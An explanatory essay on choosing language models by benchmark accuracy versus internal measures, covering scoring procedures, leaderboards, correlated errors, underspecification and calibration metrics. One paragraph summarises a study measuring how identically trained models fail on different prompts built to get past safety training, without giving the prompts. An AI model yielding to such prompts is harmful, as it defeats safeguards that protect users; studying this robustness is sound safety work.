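# Choosing a language model by accuracy alone, and the case for internal criteria

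## What does it mean to choose a language model by accuracy?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers have released thousands of these models, and organisations usually choose between them by accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly. Engineers and buyers look up accuracy on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by their scores on standard tests. Some researchers now propose also using internal criteria, which are measures computed from the numbers inside a model rather than from its test answers.

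Suppose a city records office wants a model to summarise case files and answer staff questions about them. The files are confidential, so the office wants to run the model on its own machines. It therefore needs an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download. Its budget covers one modest graphics processor, so it looks for a model with about seven billion parameters, which several developers offer.

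The City of Amsterdam has done a similar exercise. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models in Dutch for use by civil servants. The table shows five models close in size to the office's. Factuality is based on three multiple-choice tests translated into Dutch. Honesty is the share of 530 prompts on which a model correctly stated that it could not or should not answer. Both are given as levels from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

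| Model | Factuality | Honesty | Cost per 1,000 prompts | Energy per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 2 | 2 | $0.07 | 0.006 kWh |
| Command R 7B | 2 | 1 | $0.06 | 0.005 kWh |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 2 | $0.07 | 0.006 kWh |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1 | 1 | $0.08 | 0.006 kWh |
| Qwen3 8B | 2 | 2 | $0.07 | 0.006 kWh |

Four of the five models have the same factuality level, though the levels are broad and can cover different raw scores. An office that used this column alone would rule out Mistral 7B but could not choose among the other four. The honesty column would also rule out Command R 7B. In practice, people may not consult a second column. Samson and colleagues interviewed 18 people across the city's organisation and found that even technical staff struggled to relate a benchmark number to their own project. The interviewees also said that raw scores would incline them to choose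 the top model over others that might do just as well in practice.

### How answers become a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a standard dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. The score is an average over the dataset. If f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to question i, yᵢ is the correct answer and n is the number of questions, then

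accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Freiesleben and Zezulka work with the average error, which here is one minus the accuracy.

This average estimates how often the model would be right on fresh questions from the same source. The estimate is sound if the test questions played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough. Language models are trained on huge crawls of the web, where many benchmarks are also published, so nobody can be sure that the first condition holds. If the training data included the test questions, memorization inflates the score, a problem researchers call contamination. The number of questions is easier to check. At an accuracy near 50%, 100 questions give a standard error of five percentage points, while the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice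 test of general knowledge, give about 0.4 percentage points.

None of these conditions concerns the records office's files. Predicting a model's performance on those files from its benchmark score is a further inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that each such inference needs its own stated assumptions, with evidence for them.

A model's accuracy score also depends on how its answers are marked. One MMLU question is about how glucose enters a muscle cell and has four options, A to D. A tester can take the letter to which the model gives the highest probability, check an answer that the model writes, or take the full answer, letter and wording together, with the highest probability. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran all three procedures on the same models in 2023. Its *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that LLaMA 7B scored 35.1% on letter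 probabilities, 33.9% on written answers and 34.2% on full-answer probabilities. Falcon 7B scored 25.4%, 27.8% and 35.0%. On the same questions, Falcon 7B was therefore slightly ahead on full-answer probabilities and six to ten points behind under the other two procedures. When an office compares scores from two developers' announcements, the difference may come from the marking procedures.

### How a leaderboard combines scores

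Hugging Face built its Open LLM Leaderboard to avoid this problem by running every model itself on the same questions in the same order. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes the second version, which averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test knowledge, MuSR tests reasoning over long texts, MATH uses competition math problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and BBH is a mixture of hard reasoning tasks.

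A plain average would mislead, because guessing earns different amounts on different tests. A random guesser scores 50% with two options, 10% with ten, and roughly nothing on a free-text maths problem. The leaderboard therefore subtracted the chance baseline and stretched the remainder to a scale of 0 to 100:

normalised score = 100 × (raw − chance) / (1 − chance)

Scores below chance became 0. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the example of a raw score of 0.60 on GPQA, where questions have four options and the chance score is therefore 0.25. The normalized score is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.4667, or 46.67 out of 100. If the parts of a benchmark have different numbers of options, each part is normalized before the scores are averaged. Raw scores of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.60 on MuSR's three parts, which have two, five and three options, become 40, 25 and 40, for an average of 35.

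Correcting scores for chance can reverse a ranking. In an example from Hugging Face, model A scores 0 on a free-text test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw averages, 26 to 25. After the correction, A scores 0 and 4 and B scores 10 and 0, so B leads on average, 5 to 2. Both models scored close to the 50 expected from guessing on the two-option test, so the correction cut A's lead there from 12 points to 4.

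The Open LLM Leaderboard's final average gave all six benchmarks equal weight. A records office has little use for competition mathematics but may care a lot about whether a model follows instructions such as "reply in under fifty words", so the overall rank can be a poor guide even when every score is correct. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* advises users to compare models of the same size class, look across several tasks, and then test the model themselves. The leaderboard has since closed, as burtenshaw, of Hugging Face's staff, announced in March 2025. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reported that benchmark datasets on the company's site can now host their own leaderboards and collect results from the models' pages.

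### Why accuracy became the default

Accuracy became prominent partly because of a funding problem. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had paid for AI research that delivered far less than promised, and its staff needed a way to tell whether anything was improving. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the agency responded in the late 1980s by fixing a concrete task, publishing data for building systems, and scoring every system on data its builders had not seen. A funder could then compare rival systems without understanding how any of them worked.

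The method still requires few questions. Amsterdam's researchers used only 100 selected questions for each factuality test, with a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The resulting rankings are also fairly stable, at least in some fields. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, image recognition models kept much the same order when researchers moved to a new dataset, although their accuracies changed. Rankings of language models have been less stable. The models differ in how much test-like material their training data contained, and when a benchmark combines rankings from many tasks, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

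Accuracy is most closely tied to the task when the office sets its own test. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) define the best model as the one with the highest average score on the office's own queries, marked against reference answers. Under that definition, a high score is the goal itself rather than a proxy for it. Somebody has to supply the reference answers, and their method, Select-LLM, reduces that work by choosing the queries on which the models most likely to be best give the most dissimilar answers. Across 23 datasets, it found the best model with up to 81.8% fewer annotated queries than the strongest competing method, and it needs only the models' output text. Any internal criterion has to compete with testing on a small, well-chosen set of the office's own queries.

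### One token's path through a model

Internal criteria use quantities computed while a model processes text. Suppose the office's prompt ends with "The applicant must renew the permit within". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In many models of this size, a vector is a list of about four thousand numbers. The vector for "within" then passes through a stack of layers, often around thirty. In each layer, a step called attention adds information to this vector from earlier tokens, such as "renew" and "permit".

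The layer then passes the vector through thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers and applies a fixed function to it, producing a single number called the neuron's activation. The layer adds the neurons' combined output back to the vector. The weights in all these sums are parameters, which stay the same for every text. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, and it changes from layer to layer and from text to text.

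After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state for "within" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, called the next-token distribution. It might put 0.5 on "thirty" and 0.2 on "six", and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. The program picks one token, often the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so someone reading the answer sees only the chosen tokens.

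Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. For probabilities p(v) over the possible tokens v,

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

With two outcomes, "yes" and "no", at 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. It falls to 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.1, to 0.08 bits at 0.99 and 0.01, and to 0 at certainty. Swapping the two probabilities does not change the entropy, so a model that puts 0.9 on the wrong answer has the same entropy as one that puts 0.9 on the right answer. Low entropy is a sign of confidence, but it does not measure calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers.

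### Three kinds of evidence and the access they need

The office could collect scored answers, the models' confidence in those answers, and internal measurements. Scoring answers requires only the output text, so the office can do it for any model, including commercial ones that run on the seller's computers.

Testers usually measure a model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that some commercial services return these probabilities for only a few top tokens and others return none. Without them, a tester can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer recurs, but this costs more.

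Internal measurements use the model's weights, or the hidden states and neuron activations from running it. In practice, the tester needs a copy of the model or a special interface to it. The entropy of the raw next-token distribution also counts as an internal measurement because the tester can compute it without marking any answers, though this requires only the token probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

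*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives standard names for these degrees of access. Black-box access allows a tester only to send queries and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some further information, such as token probabilities or some activations, and white-box access covers the whole system, including the ability to retrain it. Outside testers of the leading commercial models often have only black-box access, but the records office can download every candidate on its list and measure whatever it likes.

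### The argument for internal criteria

The case for using that access runs in four steps:

1. Models with equal accuracy can differ in ways that the score hides.
2. Some of these differences matter in use.
3. Internal measures detect them.
4. Internal measures should therefore count in choosing a model.

In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) argue along these lines for using a profile of three internal measures alongside accuracy.

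Each step needs its own evidence. Finding a difference in hidden states proves little, since any two separately trained models will differ in this way. The difference matters only if it shows up in results the office cares about, such as a wrong date in a summary or a query that staff have to redo. Showing that an internal measure can detect such differences takes still more evidence, because the measure has to track those results across models, including models that weren't used to develop it.

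Even an internal measure that passes all of these checks may add nothing to information that is easier to get. In Amsterdam, a further 530 prompts and a panel of three language models judging the replies were enough to distinguish Command R 7B from the three other models at its factuality level, without anyone examining hidden states. An internal measure is worth the office's effort only if it improves on the choice the office would make using accuracy, size and output tests like these.

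## How can two equally accurate models behave differently?

Suppose the records office tries two models on 1,000 questions and each gets 800 right. Their scores don't show which questions each model missed. The number of questions that only one model got right could be as low as 0, if they missed the same 200, or as high as 400 (40% of the test), if they missed entirely different ones. In general, two models with the same accuracy a, where a is at least one half, can differ in correctness on up to 2(1 − a) of the questions.

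Where a real pair falls between 0 and 40% depends on how strongly the models' errors go together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge the same false claims, and the same algebra holds for any test. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the share of questions that both models miss is

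J = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

and the share on which exactly one model is right is p₁ + p₂ − 2J. With both error rates at 0.2, this comes to 32% if the errors are independent and 16% if their correlation is 0.5. More precise accuracy scores would not help the office find this number. It has to compare the two sets of answers question by question, which costs nothing extra once it has run the test.

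The scores are also estimates. An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so "equally accurate" usually means the test was too small to separate the models. When both models answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right help show which is better. If the models are equally accurate and exactly one is right on 5% of 1,000 questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 2 points if exactly one is right on 40%.

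McNemar's test compares two models using only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) applied it to 15 models' answers to 305 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5%, significantly better than every other model. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 scored 86.9%, 85.9% and 85.6%, and did not differ significantly from one another. Manrique and colleagues concluded that the models form a few tiers and that the order within a tier means little.

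### Similar scores, different answers

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used existing answers to the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and 448 questions from GPQA to measure how often each pair of models gave different answers. Pairs with comparable accuracy disagreed on 16–66% of MMLU-Pro questions and 17–65% of GPQA questions. Among models above 60% accuracy, the ranges were 16–38% and 17–32%.

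These figures include questions where both models are wrong but choose different options, unlike the disagreement in the office's example. The highest rates also involve weak models, which can disagree more often than accurate ones. Two models at 80% accuracy could not differ on 66% of the answers. Still, a disagreement of 16% or more between good models is a lot for an office that had planned to treat them as interchangeable.

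The models ran with fixed prompts and without random sampling, so Yang and Wang attribute the disagreement to systematic differences in how the models represent and reason about information. Some of it may instead come from a preference for certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was this preference, which stayed with the letter when the options were reordered. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it can't account for most disagreement between strong models. Still, a tester should reorder the options before treating a difference in answers as a difference in knowledge.

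Whether the disagreement matters depends on what the errors have in common. Yang and Wang show this by simulating 10,000 patients. In the simulation, a researcher uses a model to find adverse reactions in patients' notes, then estimates how a new drug affects the chance of a reaction. The true effect is a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Reactions missed, new drug | Reactions missed, comparison drug | Estimated effect |
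|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 85.0% | 15% | 15% | 0.62 |
| Misses more on the new drug | 93.6% | 25% | 1% | 0.37 |
| Misses more on the comparison drug | 93.8% | 3% | 30% | 1.43 |

The second and third annotators have almost the same accuracy, yet one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. The first annotator is wrong more than twice as often, but its estimate is slightly closer to the truth than either of theirs. A records office that used a model to count complaints by district could have the same problem. If the model tended to miss complaints written in informal language, it would undercount complaints in districts where people write that way, even if its overall accuracy were high.

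Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with language models in place of the human coders. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools. Trained raters had scored the pupils' essays, and their scores gave an effect of 0.44. When eight language models scored the same essays, the estimated effects were all positive but ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B, which is 84% higher. Gemma-3-27B came closest to the original estimate, although Gpt-oss-120B's scores correlated best with the human ones.

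The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it links them to bad news. With the original coders' labels, the difference was positive, at about 0.24. It was also positive with labels from Gpt-oss-20B and Gpt-oss-120B, but negative with labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Gemma-3-27B and Gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the news fragments.

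These re-analyses show that the choice of model can change a conclusion. They are weaker evidence about *equally accurate* models, because the models ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters and Yang and Wang did not match them on accuracy for either task. The simulation isolates the effect of the error pattern, but it uses invented annotators. The Russian task also requires a judgment about implied credit, and careful people might disagree about that.

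### Shared mistakes

A year earlier, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 349 models on MMLU-Pro and 71 on the original MMLU, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On MMLU, the figures were 60% and 33%. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture. It also rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

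Both findings can hold because they use different denominators. Yang and Wang divide by all the questions, and Kim and colleagues divide by the questions that both models missed. Take two models with 70% accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions, and suppose that they miss 180 of the same questions and agree on 60% of those:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 580 |
| Only the first model right | 120 |
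| Only the second model right | 120 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 108 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 72 |

The models give different answers to 312 questions, or 31%, well within Yang and Wang's range. They also miss the same question twice as often as they would if their errors were independent, and they usually make the same mistake on it.

Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 questions about Colombian law. All 15 models answered the same 95 questions correctly and missed another 5. On the remaining 205 (67%), some models were right and others were wrong. Part of this split reflects ability, since the models' accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. But when models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

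The split gives the records office a reason to care which model it picks, but because the models also share mistakes, it shouldn't rely on a second model to catch the first one's errors. A majority vote of Manrique and colleagues' 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Choosing a checker from another developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues used small classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from the hidden states of 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

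Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which may understate how often models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that almost none of the multiple-choice questions on GPQA or MMLU-Pro were missed by all 67 leading models it covers. When the models had to answer GPQA questions without seeing options, some questions were missed by all of them. Forecasting also has no options to choose from, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

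### Different ways to be wrong

So far, a miss has meant a wrong answer, but a model can also lose the point by not reaching an answer at all. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, collected 2,550 outputs from three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models on 150 competition mathematics problems and 150 school science questions. Before marking anything, they recorded how each output ended. It could:

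- hit the length limit with no final answer
- hit the limit after giving one
- stop by itself without an answer that the marking program could read
- finish with a readable answer, right or wrong

On mathematics, 49 of the 450 Qwen outputs and 5 of the 300 DeepSeek outputs reached the 2,048-token limit before giving a final answer. None of the science outputs did. Automatic marking counted 77 of the Qwen mathematics outputs and 75 of the DeepSeek ones as failures, for accuracies of 82.9% and 75.0%. Unfinished answers therefore made up nearly two-thirds of the Qwen failures and one in fifteen of the DeepSeek failures.

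An office can often fix an unfinished answer by raising the token limit, and staff can at least see that the answer is missing, whereas a finished wrong answer looks like any other. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models, all five unfinished cases disappeared, but only three became correct. They did not run the Qwen models on mathematics at the higher limit, so nobody knows how many of the 49 would have become correct.

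The marking mattered even more than the length limit. Yang and Hou suspected that the program had rejected some correct answers, so they sent doubtful cases to a panel of three language models. After the panel's review, the Qwen lead of 7.9 points became a DeepSeek lead of 6.9. This reversal doesn't show that DeepSeek was really ahead, because the panel reviewed 70 DeepSeek outputs and only 24 Qwen outputs at that limit, which gave the DeepSeek models more chances to gain points. A buyer who saw only the final percentages would not know that the order depended on which answers were reviewed.

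### Why training leaves behaviour open

Underspecification helps explain why models with equal scores can behave differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. Which of these models the procedure produces depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

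D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a defect in the data. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous, and researchers found that one image model relied heavily on the ink. Such a model does well on held-out photographs with the same ink and badly in a clinic where lesions are unmarked. Any model trained to do well on those photographs should have the same fault. Underspecification instead predicts that models trained by the same procedure will differ from each other in use.

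To test whether equally accurate models behave differently, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same system several times, changing only details such as the random seed, and checked that the held-out scores stayed the same. They then ran stress tests, such as scoring subgroups separately, adding noise to images or altering one detail of an input. The models' results on these tests varied in every field they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

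Those experiments predate today's language models, but *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 150 of them, each with one billion parameters. The researchers started with models that others had trained on 25 datasets, using three random seeds per dataset, and gave each model the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time. They then measured how often each resulting model failed to refuse each of 3,212 prompts designed to get around that training, and correlated these rates between models. The correlation was 0.984 between two models from the same original run, which differed only in their safety-training seed. It fell to 0.811 when the original runs used different seeds, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when they also used different datasets.

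Which prompts a model failed on therefore depended much more on its training run than on its data. But the dataset accounted for more of the variation in models' average failure rate (49%) than the training run did (32%). Two runs on the same data can thus have similar averages and still fail on different prompts, as D'Amour and colleagues' account would predict.

The size of the effect in the office's seven-billion-parameter models is uncertain. A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and Chang and colleagues tested no models above one billion parameters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the next-token distributions of larger models trained with different seeds became more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But the office is comparing models from different developers,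 which differ in far more than their seeds.

### The case for better outside tests

Almost all of these differences appeared in the models' outputs, which supports the objection that the remedy for an incomplete accuracy score is better tests rather than internal criteria. D'Amour and colleagues themselves recommended testing explicitly for each behaviour an application needs.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extend this reply in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Models have had unequal exposure to test-like material, so the researchers gave every model the same practice before the test. They fine-tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters (continued their training briefly on new data), separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's training questions. They then ranked the models on each benchmark's test questions.

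Kendall's τ compares two rankings by taking the share of model pairs that both put in the same order and subtracting the share that they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average. With it, the average τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed poorly without the extra training, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84 with it.

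This helps an office that intends to fine-tune a model on its own files, because a ranking made after equal preparation is more likely to hold for those files. Zhang and colleagues also found a way to predict such rankings without marked answers, using perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in ordinary text, so lower is better. A tester can compute it from token probabilities alone, which makes it a simple alternative to the more elaborate internal measures. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the rankings afterwards with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, which an office would normally use to answer questions, the average τ was only 0.51.

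The method requires training data for every benchmark and permission to fine-tune every model, which some commercial providers do not readily give. The choice of data also affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on the same test varied by over 16%. They propose a version that needs only one example with a known answer. The model trains on that example and then on the test questions, using its own most common answer to each question as the target. Changing the starting example changed the accuracy by less than 1%. After this training, specially trained reasoning models lost most of their lead over their base models, although models trained on the outputs of a stronger model kept an advantage.

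A more basic limit is that the method measures what a model could do after training. If the office plans to run a model exactly as downloaded, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing that version directly. Their rankings also still compare averages. Two models that score equally after the same training may miss different questions, reach their length limits at different rates or make most of their errors on one kind of file. To find these differences, the office would have to sort each model's errors on the office's own files by type, and it would need enough marked examples of each type to tell a real weakness from chance.

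## What do confidence and calibration add to accuracy?

Staff at the records office cannot check every answer a model gives, so it would help if they could use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and attach a confidence to every answer. Model A always gives 90% confidence. Model B gives 98% on 900 questions, of which it gets 882 right, and 18% on the other 100, of which it gets 18 right.

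Both models' confidence matches their results. A is right on 90% of the answers it rates at 90%, and B is right on 98% of the answers it rates at 98% and 18% of those it rates at 18%. But if a person checks and corrects B's 100 doubtful answers, only 18 errors remain. A's answers all carry the same confidence, so the person would have to pick 100 at random, and about 90 errors would remain.

### Calibration and discrimination

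A and B are equally well calibrated, but B has better discrimination, which means its confidence scores are better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Researchers measure calibration and discrimination with different metrics.

Expected calibration error covers calibration. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

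expected calibration error = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total, and accₘ and confₘ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Models A and B both score 0, the best possible result. A model that always gave 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time would score 0.20.

Measured calibration error depends on how answers are grouped into confidence bins. Suppose a model gives 91% confidence on 500 questions and gets them all right, then gives 99% confidence on another 500 and gets 90% right. With narrow bins, its calibration error is 0.09. With one bin from 90% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the error is 0, even though the model is less accurate on the questions where it is more confident.

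The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the result yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Model A scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Model B averages 0.0196 on its confident answers and 0.1476 on its doubtful ones, so it scores 0.9 × 0.0196 + 0.1 × 0.1476, or about 0.032. A model gets its best expected Brier score by giving its true chance of being right. But the score mixes calibration and discrimination with accuracy. A model with accuracy a that always gives a as its confidence scores a(1 − a), which shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

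Discrimination has its own score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

where c⁺ is the confidence of the correct answer and c⁻ that of the wrong one. Every comparison is a tie for model A, so it scores 0.5, the same as chance. For model B, a correct answer comes from the 98% group with probability 882/900, or 0.98, and a wrong answer comes from the 18% group with probability 0.82. The correct answer therefore ranks higher with probability 0.98 × 0.82 = 0.804. The two tie with probability 0.193, which adds 0.096 and brings the AUROC to 0.90. If B gave 60% and 50% in place of 98% and 18%, it would be badly calibrated, but its AUROC would still be 0.90 because the order would not change.

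### Where a confidence score comes from

A tester can take confidence from token probabilities, from the model's own words, or from agreement among repeated answers. With token probabilities, if the model gives "thirty" a probability of 0.5 and then "days" 0.96, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.48. Long answers get low products, so testers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which raises the confidence here to √0.48 = 0.69. Some of the remaining probability goes to "30 days", which means the same thing. Token probabilities are also used to compute the entropy floor, one of the measures in Latent Performance Profiling.

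Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage works even for commercial models that return only text, but the percentages tend to be coarse. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that on one task, 91% of the estimates from models without special training in reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, they found that the stated percentages had calibration errors similar to those of token probabilities, and often slightly lower. Token probabilities are hard to use when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the answer may already appear in the reasoning, making its token nearly certain.

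When a model answers the same question several times, its confidence is the share of answers that agree, so it is 80% if eight of ten answers are "thirty days" in some wording. A person or program has to group the answers by meaning. Repetition does not help with a mistake that the model makes every time, but it can expose guesswork. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for one researcher's doctoral dissertation.

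Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the same model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and poorly calibrated on another. A calibration score therefore means little unless the tester says which signal it describes.

### Equal accuracy, unequal confidence

A Finnish hospital study comes close to the records office's situation. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, ran open-weight models on a closed system and asked them 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients. In the multiple-choice version, they computed a probability for each answer option from its tokens and used the highest as the model's confidence. Five models had accuracies within two percentage points of each other:

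| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.7% | 0.123 | −0.123 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.1% | 0.083 | −0.066 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 0.039 | +0.038 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94.1% | 0.045 | +0.023 |
| MedGemma-27B | 93.7% | 0.193 | −0.193 |

Llama-3.1-70B has three times the calibration error of Llama-3.3-70B, but the last column shows that it is underconfident. Its average confidence was about 83%, well below its accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B was overconfident, with an average confidence of about 99% and an accuracy of 95%. Expected calibration error doesn't distinguish between these two faults. A hospital that relied on these confidence scores would waste time double-checking the first model's answers and miss some of the second model's errors.

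Some of the caution may come from how the researchers computed confidence. They averaged the log-probabilities of each option's tokens before comparing options, which pulls the options' scores closer together. For example, if two two-token options had probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01, comparing them directly would give the first a confidence of 99%, while averaging first would give about 90%. But the researchers used the same calculation for every model, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two Llamas.

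Llama-3.3-70B had a low calibration error overall, but in its worst bin, confidence and accuracy differed by 64 percentage points. That bin can't have held many answers, or the overall error would have been larger, and a small bin can show a large gap by chance. Still, low-confidence answers are the ones staff would want to single out. The calibration figures don't show which Llama model is better at that, because they don't measure discrimination.

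ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and put them to 15 models three times each, asking for an answer and a percentage confidence in it. Two commercial models were almost equally accurate but had different Brier scores, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 69.0% right with a Brier score of 0.145, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69.4% right with a Brier score of 0.213. A model with 69.4% accuracy would score 0.212 by giving 69.4% as its confidence every time. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages were therefore no more useful than a single fixed number, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's were much more useful.

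At the top of the same table, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on a Brier score of 0.103, with accuracies of 76.0% and 82.7%. If each model had always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy, they would have scored 0.182 and 0.143, so Claude Opus made up for its lower accuracy by gaining more from varying its confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus the better calibrated of the two based on unrounded Brier scores, but the scores varied from run to run by more than the difference between the two models.

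Michael and colleagues found a wider spread in calibration with a test called LifeEval. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at death and estimates how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the exact probability, so nobody has to grade the answers. Ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 53.8%, but their calibration errors were 0.025 and 0.098. Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0% with a calibration error of 0.267, because its average confidence was about 80%. The scores are close partly because even the best possible guesses would have scored only 56.8%.

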